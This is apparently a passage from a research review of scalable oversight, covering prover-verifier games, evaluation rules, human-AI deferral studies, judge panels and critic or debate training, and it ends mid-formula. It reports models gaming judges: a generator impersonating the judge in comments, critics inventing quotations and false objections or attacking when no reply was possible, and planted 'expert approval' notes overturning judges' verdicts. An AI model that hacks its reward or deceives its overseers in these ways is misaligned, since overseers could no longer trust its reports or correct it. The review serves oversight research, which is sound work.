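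Checkability training also improved the provers' accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original figures as about 60% accuracy for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only to be correct. A developer who wants the most capable model therefore has a reason to skip checkability training.

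Kim and Lee's remedy is to separate solving from explaining. They first train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator, which receives the true answer so that it can avoid it, writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and the verifier trains on the output of both. To guard against the solver's mistakes, the honest translator's reward depends on whether the solver was right. If it was, a more convincing version raises the reward. If it was wrong, the translator must still report the solver's answer, but an unusually convincing version lowers the reward.

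On 1,024 grade-school problems kept out of training, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, because the translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did the solving and translating, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 was the verifier.

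The experiment gives good evidence that translation can preserve accuracy, but much weaker evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. The honest translations also grew shorter and more orderly, but Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers. The solver was still wrong on 43% of the problems. For each of those, the translator is meant to produce a tidy solution with a wrong answer, so the overseer depends on the verifier to reject it.

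## Fixing the evaluation procedure before the argument is read

For many answers, nobody has a test with a known chance of catching an error, so the overseer has to use judgement. The overseer can still decide how to judge before reading the model's argument. This gives the argument fewer ways to affect approval, though the model can still write what it likes (a later section covers limits on that).

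| Rule the overseer sets in advance | Influence the rule is meant to block |
|---|---|
| Record an answer before seeing the model's | The overseer starts from the model's answer and looks for reasons to agree |
| Write down the criteria and the pass mark | The argument persuades the overseer that a fault is minor, or that the answer's strengths are what matter |
| Hide the author and any earlier verdicts | Reputation or someone else's approval replaces checking |
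| Score each part separately | One impressive part raises the scores of the others |
| Give different parts to different judges | A judge who has accepted the early steps reads the later ones charitably |
| Combine several judges by a fixed rule | Persuading one judge is enough |

These rules can stop an argument from overriding what the judge knows or could find out. They don't add to the judge's knowledge of the subject, so their value depends on how much the judge knows or could find out.

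### Recording an answer first

An overseer who writes down an answer and a confidence level before reading the model's argument can see whether the argument changed either, and can demand a specific, checked reason for any change. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that people working with an AI do worse when they see its answer and reasons before attempting the problem. Participants in the 2022 study preferred to ask the model for individual facts before asking about the question as a whole, and one wrote that this avoided being primed to believe false answers.

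Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable model by talking to it. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model about exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, or about stories of 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to consult. On the exam questions, people alone averaged 57.2%, the model at its best scored 65.6%, and people with the model averaged 75.4%. On the stories, the figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Each task had results from only four people, and participants learned the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not.

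Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and offer a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong answer, and accuracy was highest when participants sent none. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

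This strategy can produce a large gain without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest, while the model answers 60% of each group correctly. Alone, the person scores about 55 and the model 60. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the others, the pair scores 40 + 36 = 76. These made-up figures resemble the real ones, yet the person has accepted all 24 of the model's wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions. Once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the pair scores no better than the model alone.

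The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also doesn't fit the story questions, whose answers nobody could know beforehand and where Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants there often asked the model for a quotation and searched for it in the text, so some of that gain probably came from checking.

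Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 participants and questions that few laypeople could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each participant answered four two-option questions. GPT-3.5 got three of the four right when asked directly, so the model alone scored 75%. All participants recorded a guess and a probability, questioned the model, and then answered again. Half also read arguments the model had written for both options. Participants who didn't see these paired arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model, and those who did scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

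The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), separately analyses the questions the model got wrong. Participants answered 72 of these 192 correctly. Those who had read arguments for both options did better on these questions, although this comparison was exploratory. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and their final probabilities scored worse on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. The arguments seem to have made people defer less to the model, without clearly helping them tell when they should defer.

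For the main experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. Each question had three stages:

1. The participant recorded a probability for each of the two options.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised the probabilities. One group also received six research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.
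3. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities.

Participants with the research suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference easily explained by chance. In the first of two waves of recruits, the group with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. Copying GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so participants did no better with about 16 hours of research each than they would have by deferring to the model.

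In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. This can be reasonable in a single case, because a search that turns up no objection is weak evidence that an answer is right. But participants' average log odds for the wrong answers also rose. A well-calibrated researcher's average should not rise, because what a person finds when an answer is wrong should, on balance, count against it.

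Their comments suggest this was because many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation, although their searches may have had little chance of finding one. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. This is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research. Without a group that researched first, the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing the answer from the difficulty of law and surgery for laypeople. Every participant recorded an estimate beforehand, but this did not prevent the rise in confidence. These estimates were on average barely better than even odds, so participants had little knowledge that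 recording them could protect.

Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply only to the simple procedures and settings they tested, and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They used two-option questions and lay judges, and did not test stronger procedures such as debate over several turns. Expert judges or easier material might give different results. They recommend that future experiments use a baseline called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it selects instead of one assigned at random. A judge can do well under this baseline by deferring to the model, so a procedure has to beat deference to count as useful. They also warn that hiding the model's answer may not be enough, because an overseer who trusts the model may guess what it would say.

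### Criteria, pass marks and separate scores

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a description of each score level. If an overseer sets the rubric and the pass mark before reading the model's argument, the argument cannot change the standard. Experiments with model judges suggest that changing the standard can matter a great deal. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models judge whether answers to benchmark questions were correct, and showed them the right answers. Adding an instruction to be lenient and give partial credit reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it accepted wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, one of the best judges, barely changed.

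Judges can still interpret the same rubric differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave several model judges identical criteria for 5,003 judgements on material that people had already rated. On essays by language learners, human raters put 36% of scores in the top two levels, while no language-model judge put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. On a set of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same score matched the human ratings 60% of the time, more often than any of the three language-model judges did. An overseer therefore needs to test a rubric on cases with known verdicts before relying on it.

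Scoring each criterion separately is meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. Psychologists have described this effect in human ratings since 1920. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each language-model judge with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once, and reached the same main conclusions either way. But the judges scored ordinary essays, dialogues, exam answers and chatbot replies, so the result is weak evidence about answers from a model that has learned to make one impressive part distract from a faulty one.

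### Hiding the author and earlier verdicts

Reviewers often know who produced the work and whether someone else has already approved it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which model judges favoured their own outputs and gave more credit to content labelled as an expert's. Its experiment tested whether judges resist such cues when they can check the work themselves. The judges were language models that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task.

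Each judge first assessed the work three times without a cue, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then assessed the same work three more times with a note that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers knew the truth from separate automatic checks, so they could count how often the note overturned a correct verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, it did so in up to 40% of cases. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but failed the work anyway because, according to the note, the expert had found it incomplete.

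These figures include both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected work. On four of the five sets of tasks, a note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than a note claiming success. The reverse was true for the fifth, a set of software repairs. Notes had the most influence when they stated a confident conclusion and attributed it to an expert. A note that named a source but stated no conclusion had about as little effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Notes had roughly half as much effect when they appeared in the record of the agent's work instead of in the judge's instructions. That effect still matters for oversight, because the model under review writes much of the record and could claim there that an expert had approved the work.

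Access to evidence didn't solve the problem. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Other language models classified the reversals, so the exact shares are uncertain. A checklist that made the judge cite evidence for every requirement reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts reduced it to 5%, but Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of cue the judge would face.

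Removing the note would block its influence completely, but a true note can be useful. When the judge's original verdict was wrong, the judge corrected it 30% of the time after seeing the note, and the warning reduced this to 12%. An overseer could have the judge commit to a verdict before seeing earlier ones, then order a fresh investigation if the verdicts differ. That would keep the information without letting it influence the judge's first verdict, but Brown and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

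### Giving each judge one step

In factored evaluation, each judge sees only one step of an argument, so no judge can be persuaded by the argument as a whole. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tried this with claims about film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review then assessed one step each. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. At least four people assessed every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

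When judges saw only the claims, they could not tell true from false. With the most favourable settings, factored evaluation approved 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. One setting determined how to pool the estimates for a step, and the other was the pass mark, the probability the pooled estimate had to exceed. With a different pair of settings, about a third of the false claims passed. The same judgements can look strict or lax depending on the pass mark, so an overseer has to set it beforehand, using separate cases.

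The false claims that passed under those laxer settings show a weakness of dividing up the work. In eight of the nine that Ought analysed, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation was enough to show it. A judge who had the whole review could have noticed. As with repeated checks, requiring every step to pass also rejects some true claims. If judges approve each valid step 90% of the time, a true claim with five steps passes only 59% of the time.

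Ought did not compare these judges with people who read all the steps. The two-level arguments also did not clearly outperform simpler ones, in which a judge saw the main claim with its quotations. People with a narrow view were able to reject some false claims, but the experiment doesn't show that narrowing their view improved their judgement.

### Combining judges

An overseer can appoint several judges, have them decide without consulting each other, and combine their verdicts by a rule set in advance. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge approves 20% of wrong answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three judges approve a wrong answer is

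3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10%. The table compares this with two cases in which judges share errors. In the middle row, 15% of wrong answers fool every judge, and the rest of each judge's errors are independent.

| Relation between the judges' errors | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Mostly shared | 20% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
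| Completely shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, no panel can bring false acceptance below 15%, however many judges it has. Even when judges are independent, adding more helps only if each one rejects most wrong answers. If each judge accepts 70% of wrong answers, as people did in one setup of the disputed 2024 RLHF experiment, a majority of three independent judges accepts 78% of them.

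Laddha and colleagues give a formula for the effect of shared errors. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then

variance of the share of judges who err = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

The variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 0.5, it never falls below that of two independent judges.

When Laddha and colleagues formed every possible panel of three from their five best judges, the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The gain of 0.06 percentage points is smaller than the sampling error. These judges could see the correct answer, so their shared mistakes were mainly failures to compare two answers properly. Judges who can't see the correct answer might share more or fewer mistakes.

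Rao and Callison-Burch examined whether judges of different designs make different mistakes. They compared language models with Jev, a classifier that outputs probabilities for the permitted scores and writes no reasoning. On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, three language models from different companies gave the same wrong score in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. Expected agreement was about 50% if the errors were independent, based on how often each language model gave that score to comparable items. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, agreement was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. The median of the judges' scores was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

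Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the human raters disagreed about most of the items. Even so, agreement between models from different companies is much weaker confirmation than it appears. An overseer choosing a panel needs to use cases with known answers to measure how often its members are wrong about the same items.

Bowman and colleagues' results suggest that people who consult the same model can come to share its errors. The researchers combined four participants' answers by multiplying the probabilities they gave each option. On the exam questions, this raised accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0% when participants worked without the model, but only from 75.4% to 78.0% when they worked with it. On the story questions, however, combining answers helped more when participants used the model, raising accuracy from 76.8% to 86.0%. Participants may have found different passages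 when they searched the text, but four people are too few to tell.

Multiplying probabilities also treats the judges as independent, so a shared mistake can produce near-certainty in a wrong answer. When the combined confidence of people using the model reached its maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists pooling human raters, weighting them by confidence and letting them discuss their judgements first as open questions for training AI models.

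## Critic models that look for errors in the answer

Rules for judging can protect what the overseer already knows, but they cannot show the overseer where a long answer goes wrong. A critic is a model with that task. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. A generator, the model under review, writes an answer with its supporting work.
2. The critic reads both and either names specific flaws or reports that it found none.
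3. The judge checks the named flaws, then approves or rejects the answer.

In some versions the generator may reply before the judge decides. Several of the papers below call this debate, but the critic only has to show that the generator's answer fails, without defending a rival answer.

### Why a named flaw is easier to check

A critic model can make a long answer easier to judge by pointing to a specific error. If it flags a division by zero in step 23 of a 40-step proof, the judge can start with that step. If the error is real, the judge may be able to reject the proof within a minute, because one invalid step is enough.

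This saving applies only to rejections. When the critic reports no flaw, the judge has nothing to check and depends on the critic's record of finding flaws that exist. Suppose the judge approves every answer unless a named flaw seems real. Let d be the share of wrong answers in which the critic names a real flaw, and v the chance that the judge recognises a real flaw as real. Let e be the share of correct answers to which the critic raises a false objection, and b the chance that the judge believes a false objection. Leaving aside wrong answers that the judge rejects for a bad reason,

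false acceptance rate = 1 − d × v,

share of correct answers rejected = e × b.

Suppose the critic points out a real error in 80% of wrong answers (d) and the judge confirms 90% of those errors (v). Suppose the critic also raises a false objection to 50% of correct answers (e) and the judge believes 10% of those objections (b). The judge then accepts 28% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. A judge who believes every objection without checking accepts only 20% of wrong answers but rejects half of the correct ones.

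Now suppose the critic learns to write more convincingly without finding more real flaws, and b rises from 10% to 60%. The judge still accepts 28% of wrong answers but now rejects 30% of correct ones. The overseer therefore needs protection from persuasion by the critic as well as by the model that wrote the answer.

A critic may also find a real flaw that does not show whether the answer is wrong. In the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution with an invalid step can still end in the right number. A judge that distrusts the solution may have to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than confirming one error. An overseer who must approve the proof as well as its conclusion avoids this problem, because an invalid step is reason enough to reject the proof.

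### Early critics and invented errors

OpenAI researchers built two well-known early critics. Saunders and colleagues (2022) had models criticise summaries, and CriticGPT (2024) criticised code written by other models. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both helped human evaluators find flaws, but such critics also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Larger models therefore improve oversight only if their skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their work.

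A critic can usually find more errors if it also reports possible errors it rates as less likely. Suppose it flags ten suspicious places in a program, two of which are bugs. Reporting only the two most suspicious may catch one bug and raise one false alarm, while reporting all ten catches both bugs and raises eight false alarms. A reviewer with time for ten checks is better off with the full list. But a reviewer who trusts the list without checking will change eight pieces of working code, and one who has learned to expect false alarms may dismiss the real bugs too.

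### Training a generator against a critic

In Kenton and colleagues' work, described in the first section, a generator trained on a weaker judge's approval improved at first and then learned to hack the judge. To address this, they proposed training the generator against a critic and tested the approach at Google DeepMind.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles under different instructions and was trained on both. In each role, it reasoned privately before writing text that the other player and the judge could read. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

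The judge voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Six favourable votes out of eight gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic also lost reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The rewards did not depend on the known answers, which the researchers used only to measure the effects of training.

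They tracked the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If 73 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts 66 correct and 8 wrong answers has an accuracy of 85% and scores 0.62. A judge who accepts 71 correct and 23 wrong answers has an accuracy of 75% but scores only 0.23.

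Without a critic, this coefficient fell steadily during training. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer. Peak accuracy on the validation problems was also higher:

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by training on the judge's verdicts instead of the known answers. The gain is small, at about two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak, when accuracy declined without the critic but held with it. Holding accuracy steady makes the critic more useful than a two-point gain alone would, for a developer who cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

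The transcripts help explain the difference. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to impersonate others, and the judge kept working through solutions step by step. The generator still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

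Two other changes to the baseline failed, which makes it less likely that just any added structure would have worked. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, hacking began sooner. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The reported 99.87% probability that training with the critic has the higher peak is overconfident, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled four runs with a critic and three without, and did only one run with training on known answers. They also used a learning rate four times lower in the runs with a critic, to keep the two-player training stable. Slower learning can delay hacking as well as progress, so it may account for part of the difference.

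A further experiment is less open to that objection. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. They then compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a reply from the generator. The judge's verdicts were least reliable without a critic and most reliable when the generator could reply. With the reply, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with a critic and the original, stronger judge. Adding a reply had made no difference with that judge.

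### How critics came to dominate the judge

The critic's word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without it, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's text grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

The judge tended to side with longer text, so the critic could raise its reward on every problem by writing more, without doing any mathematics. Finding a real error helped only when the answer was wrong and the critic could see why. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured length, the easiest way to raise the reward. The critic could also read the solution first and tailor its criticism to it, while the generator had to write a solution that would hold up against any criticism. Once a judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong answers earn the generator about the same reward, so training no longer favours correct ones.

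Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error at length. They also did not make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late training it rarely did, because conceding lowered its reward. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem.

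Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training they keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic. This is reasonable as long as false objections leave correct answers with higher scores than wrong ones. Suppose harsh critiques cut the acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 60% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge's verdicts would be unreliable, but correct answers would still score higher on average, so training would still favour them. But an overseer who used the same verdicts to decide whether to act on an answer would reject 70% of correct work.

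A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, seems to have had a similar result. Wells and colleagues also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to emphatically declare every solution inadequate. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

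Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions before training, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. If nine answers in ten are correct, then nine times in ten the critic can win only by getting a correct answer rejected. In the DeepMind experiment, a quarter of answers were still wrong at the peak, so an honest critic had more errors to find. But the experiments also differed in their models, training methods and limits on critique length. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques of several hundred words.

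Judge strength seems to explain part of the contrast, because DeepMind's critic started bluffing when the researchers weakened the judge and kept the same problems. The evidence is weaker for the critic's last word, which doesn't explain the contrast by itself, since DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main version.

### Whether the critic itself needs training

A critic that has never trained against the judge has had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether such a critic would be enough, using selection to simulate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker open model scored every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the generator submitted the highest-scoring of, say, ten solutions, and if the critic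 likewise chose its most damaging critique.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the generator win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a single, unselected critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and choosing the most damaging critiques added no significant gain. Zhou found that a judge's approval became much less reliable when an overseer picked the best of several proposals. An ordinary critic may be enough to counter much of that effect.

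The evidence on training conflicts. Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the generator did no better than no critic. Training can discover tricks that would almost never appear among 50 samples, and a generator could learn to get past a critic that never adapts. Arcadia's experiment could not show this, as its researchers acknowledge. Its main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the judge gave a verdict without reasoning.

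### When a critic improves the judge's verdict

Elasky and colleagues studied only the judge's verdicts and did not train any models. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic.

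The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For correct and wrong answers separately, F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct answers with the F1 for wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores zero on the wrong-answer half of the average.

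The critic helped in three of five pairings. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Generator and critic / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
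| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, which improved the baseline. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second, independent consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come only from having more text.

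Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. First, the critic must distinguish correct answers from wrong ones better than a judge who sees only the answer. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic. Second, the judge must check the critic's objections. In the same two pairings, the judges checked less when they had a critique and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead, much like the judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment that deferred to an expert's note.

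In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at finding them. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves and correctly classified 76% to 91% of solutions. This was not enough for success, since some pairings still failed. The critic's advantage over the judge separated the successes from the failures.

When the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. For example, a critic might point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through it. The critics' own mistakes were mostly endorsements of wrong answers, which the judges were then likely to approve. The critics invented relatively few objections. The judges' scores were within 3 points of their critics' scores,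 so the critic's ability largely limited how well the judge could do.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings, so a single independent critique gives about the same result with much less work. This finding applies to verdicts on finished answers, so it doesn't conflict with DeepMind's finding that a reply helped during training with a weakened judge.

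Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, and the successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account that they rewrote in June, instead emphasize a minimum level of judge capability. These explanations have different implications for overseeing models far beyond human ability. If success depends on the critic having a large advantage, the gap between human and model may help. But if the judge has to be capable enough to check the objection, a wide gap eventually makes the critic useless.

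Kenton and colleagues found a related limit when they rewarded a critic according to the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could often identify wrong solutions before it could convince the judge that they were wrong.

### Better criticism or more computation?

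The largest reduction in false acceptance comes from a small experiment that gave the checkers far more computation than the baseline. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating benchmark problems, compared a single judge with a group of five checkers on 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Each problem had one correct answer and two or three wrong ones. The judge and the checkers were all copies of GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort.

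The five checkers had different instructions. One tested whether the theorems in the argument applied, another solved the problem independently, and others looked at algebra, boundary cases and numerical results. They discussed the answer for up to five rounds, and each had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new check in every round. The group accepted an answer only if at least three checkers judged that the evidence supported it.

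| Average over three runs | Single judge | Five checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 (18%) | 3.0 (2%) |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 (48%) | 21.0 (36%) |
| Model calls per answer | 1 | up to 25 |

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance rose from about 2.9 to about 29. This is a large improvement for an overseer who can make the extra calls, and it did not come from rejecting more answers regardless of whether they were correct.

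The comparison does not show whether the discussion was necessary. Suppose an overseer used the same budget to get 25 separate verdicts from the single judge and accepted an answer on a majority vote. If the judge's errors were random from one call to the next, the vote would accept almost no wrong answers and about 59% of the correct ones, which is close to what the five checkers achieved. If the judge made the same errors every time, 25 votes would be no better than one. Cheng and colleagues report similar numbers of errors in all three runs of the single judge, but the judge could have erred on the same answers each time or on different ones.

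A single judge could also have used the budget to reason for longer, since the effort setting was low. The five instructions, the discussion and the three-vote rule all changed together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole system, including its larger budget.

### Errors that the critic also misses

All five checkers were the same model. The generator and critic were also the same model in the DeepMind experiment and in each of Elasky and colleagues' pairings. A copy of the generator can catch some of its errors, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. But if the generator has already reviewed its own work, it has removed the errors it could recognise. A copy is most likely to miss the errors that remain, so the critic may find a much smaller share of them than of errors in general.

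Checking models also tend to approve work. In *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents work in separate roles, one model decides whether the team's work is complete, and an automatic grader determines whether that verdict is correct. In 1,083 runs with a verdict, the checking models accepted 49.4% of failing work and rejected only 6.6% of valid work. Acceptance of failing work ranged from 36% to 77%, depending on whose model did the checking. Valid work was only about 1.9 times as likely to be approved as failing work. A further 942 runs ended without a verdict because of technical errors, timeouts or unfinished checks, and counting those as failures would lower the rate of false acceptance.

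*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken check were 56.2 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. At that ratio, a model that rejected 2% of its correct answers, for example, would accept about 53% of its wrong ones.

Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a critic that is too lenient with every model's answers. To distinguish these explanations, a developer can compare how often the critic catches the generator's errors with how often it catches equally difficult errors by other models. A critic from another company may help, although Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that models from different companies can share many errors. Developers should measure the detection rate d on the generator's own mistakes, because errors inserted for testing may be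 easier to spot.

### Rewards that discourage false objections

A critic rewarded only for the share of votes against the answer faces no penalty for objecting. Even when it has identified the answer as correct, any objection that might succeed earns more reward on average than conceding. This explains why DeepMind's instruction to be an honest broker had no lasting effect.

Wells and colleagues suggest a penalty for critiques that the generator can show to be spurious. Suppose the critic gains 1 if the judge upholds its objection, loses k if the judge dismisses it, and gets 0 for staying silent. Let p be the critic's estimate of the chance that the flaw is real, and assume that the judge upholds every real flaw and a share b of false objections. The expected reward for objecting is then

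p + (1 − p) × [b − k × (1 − b)].

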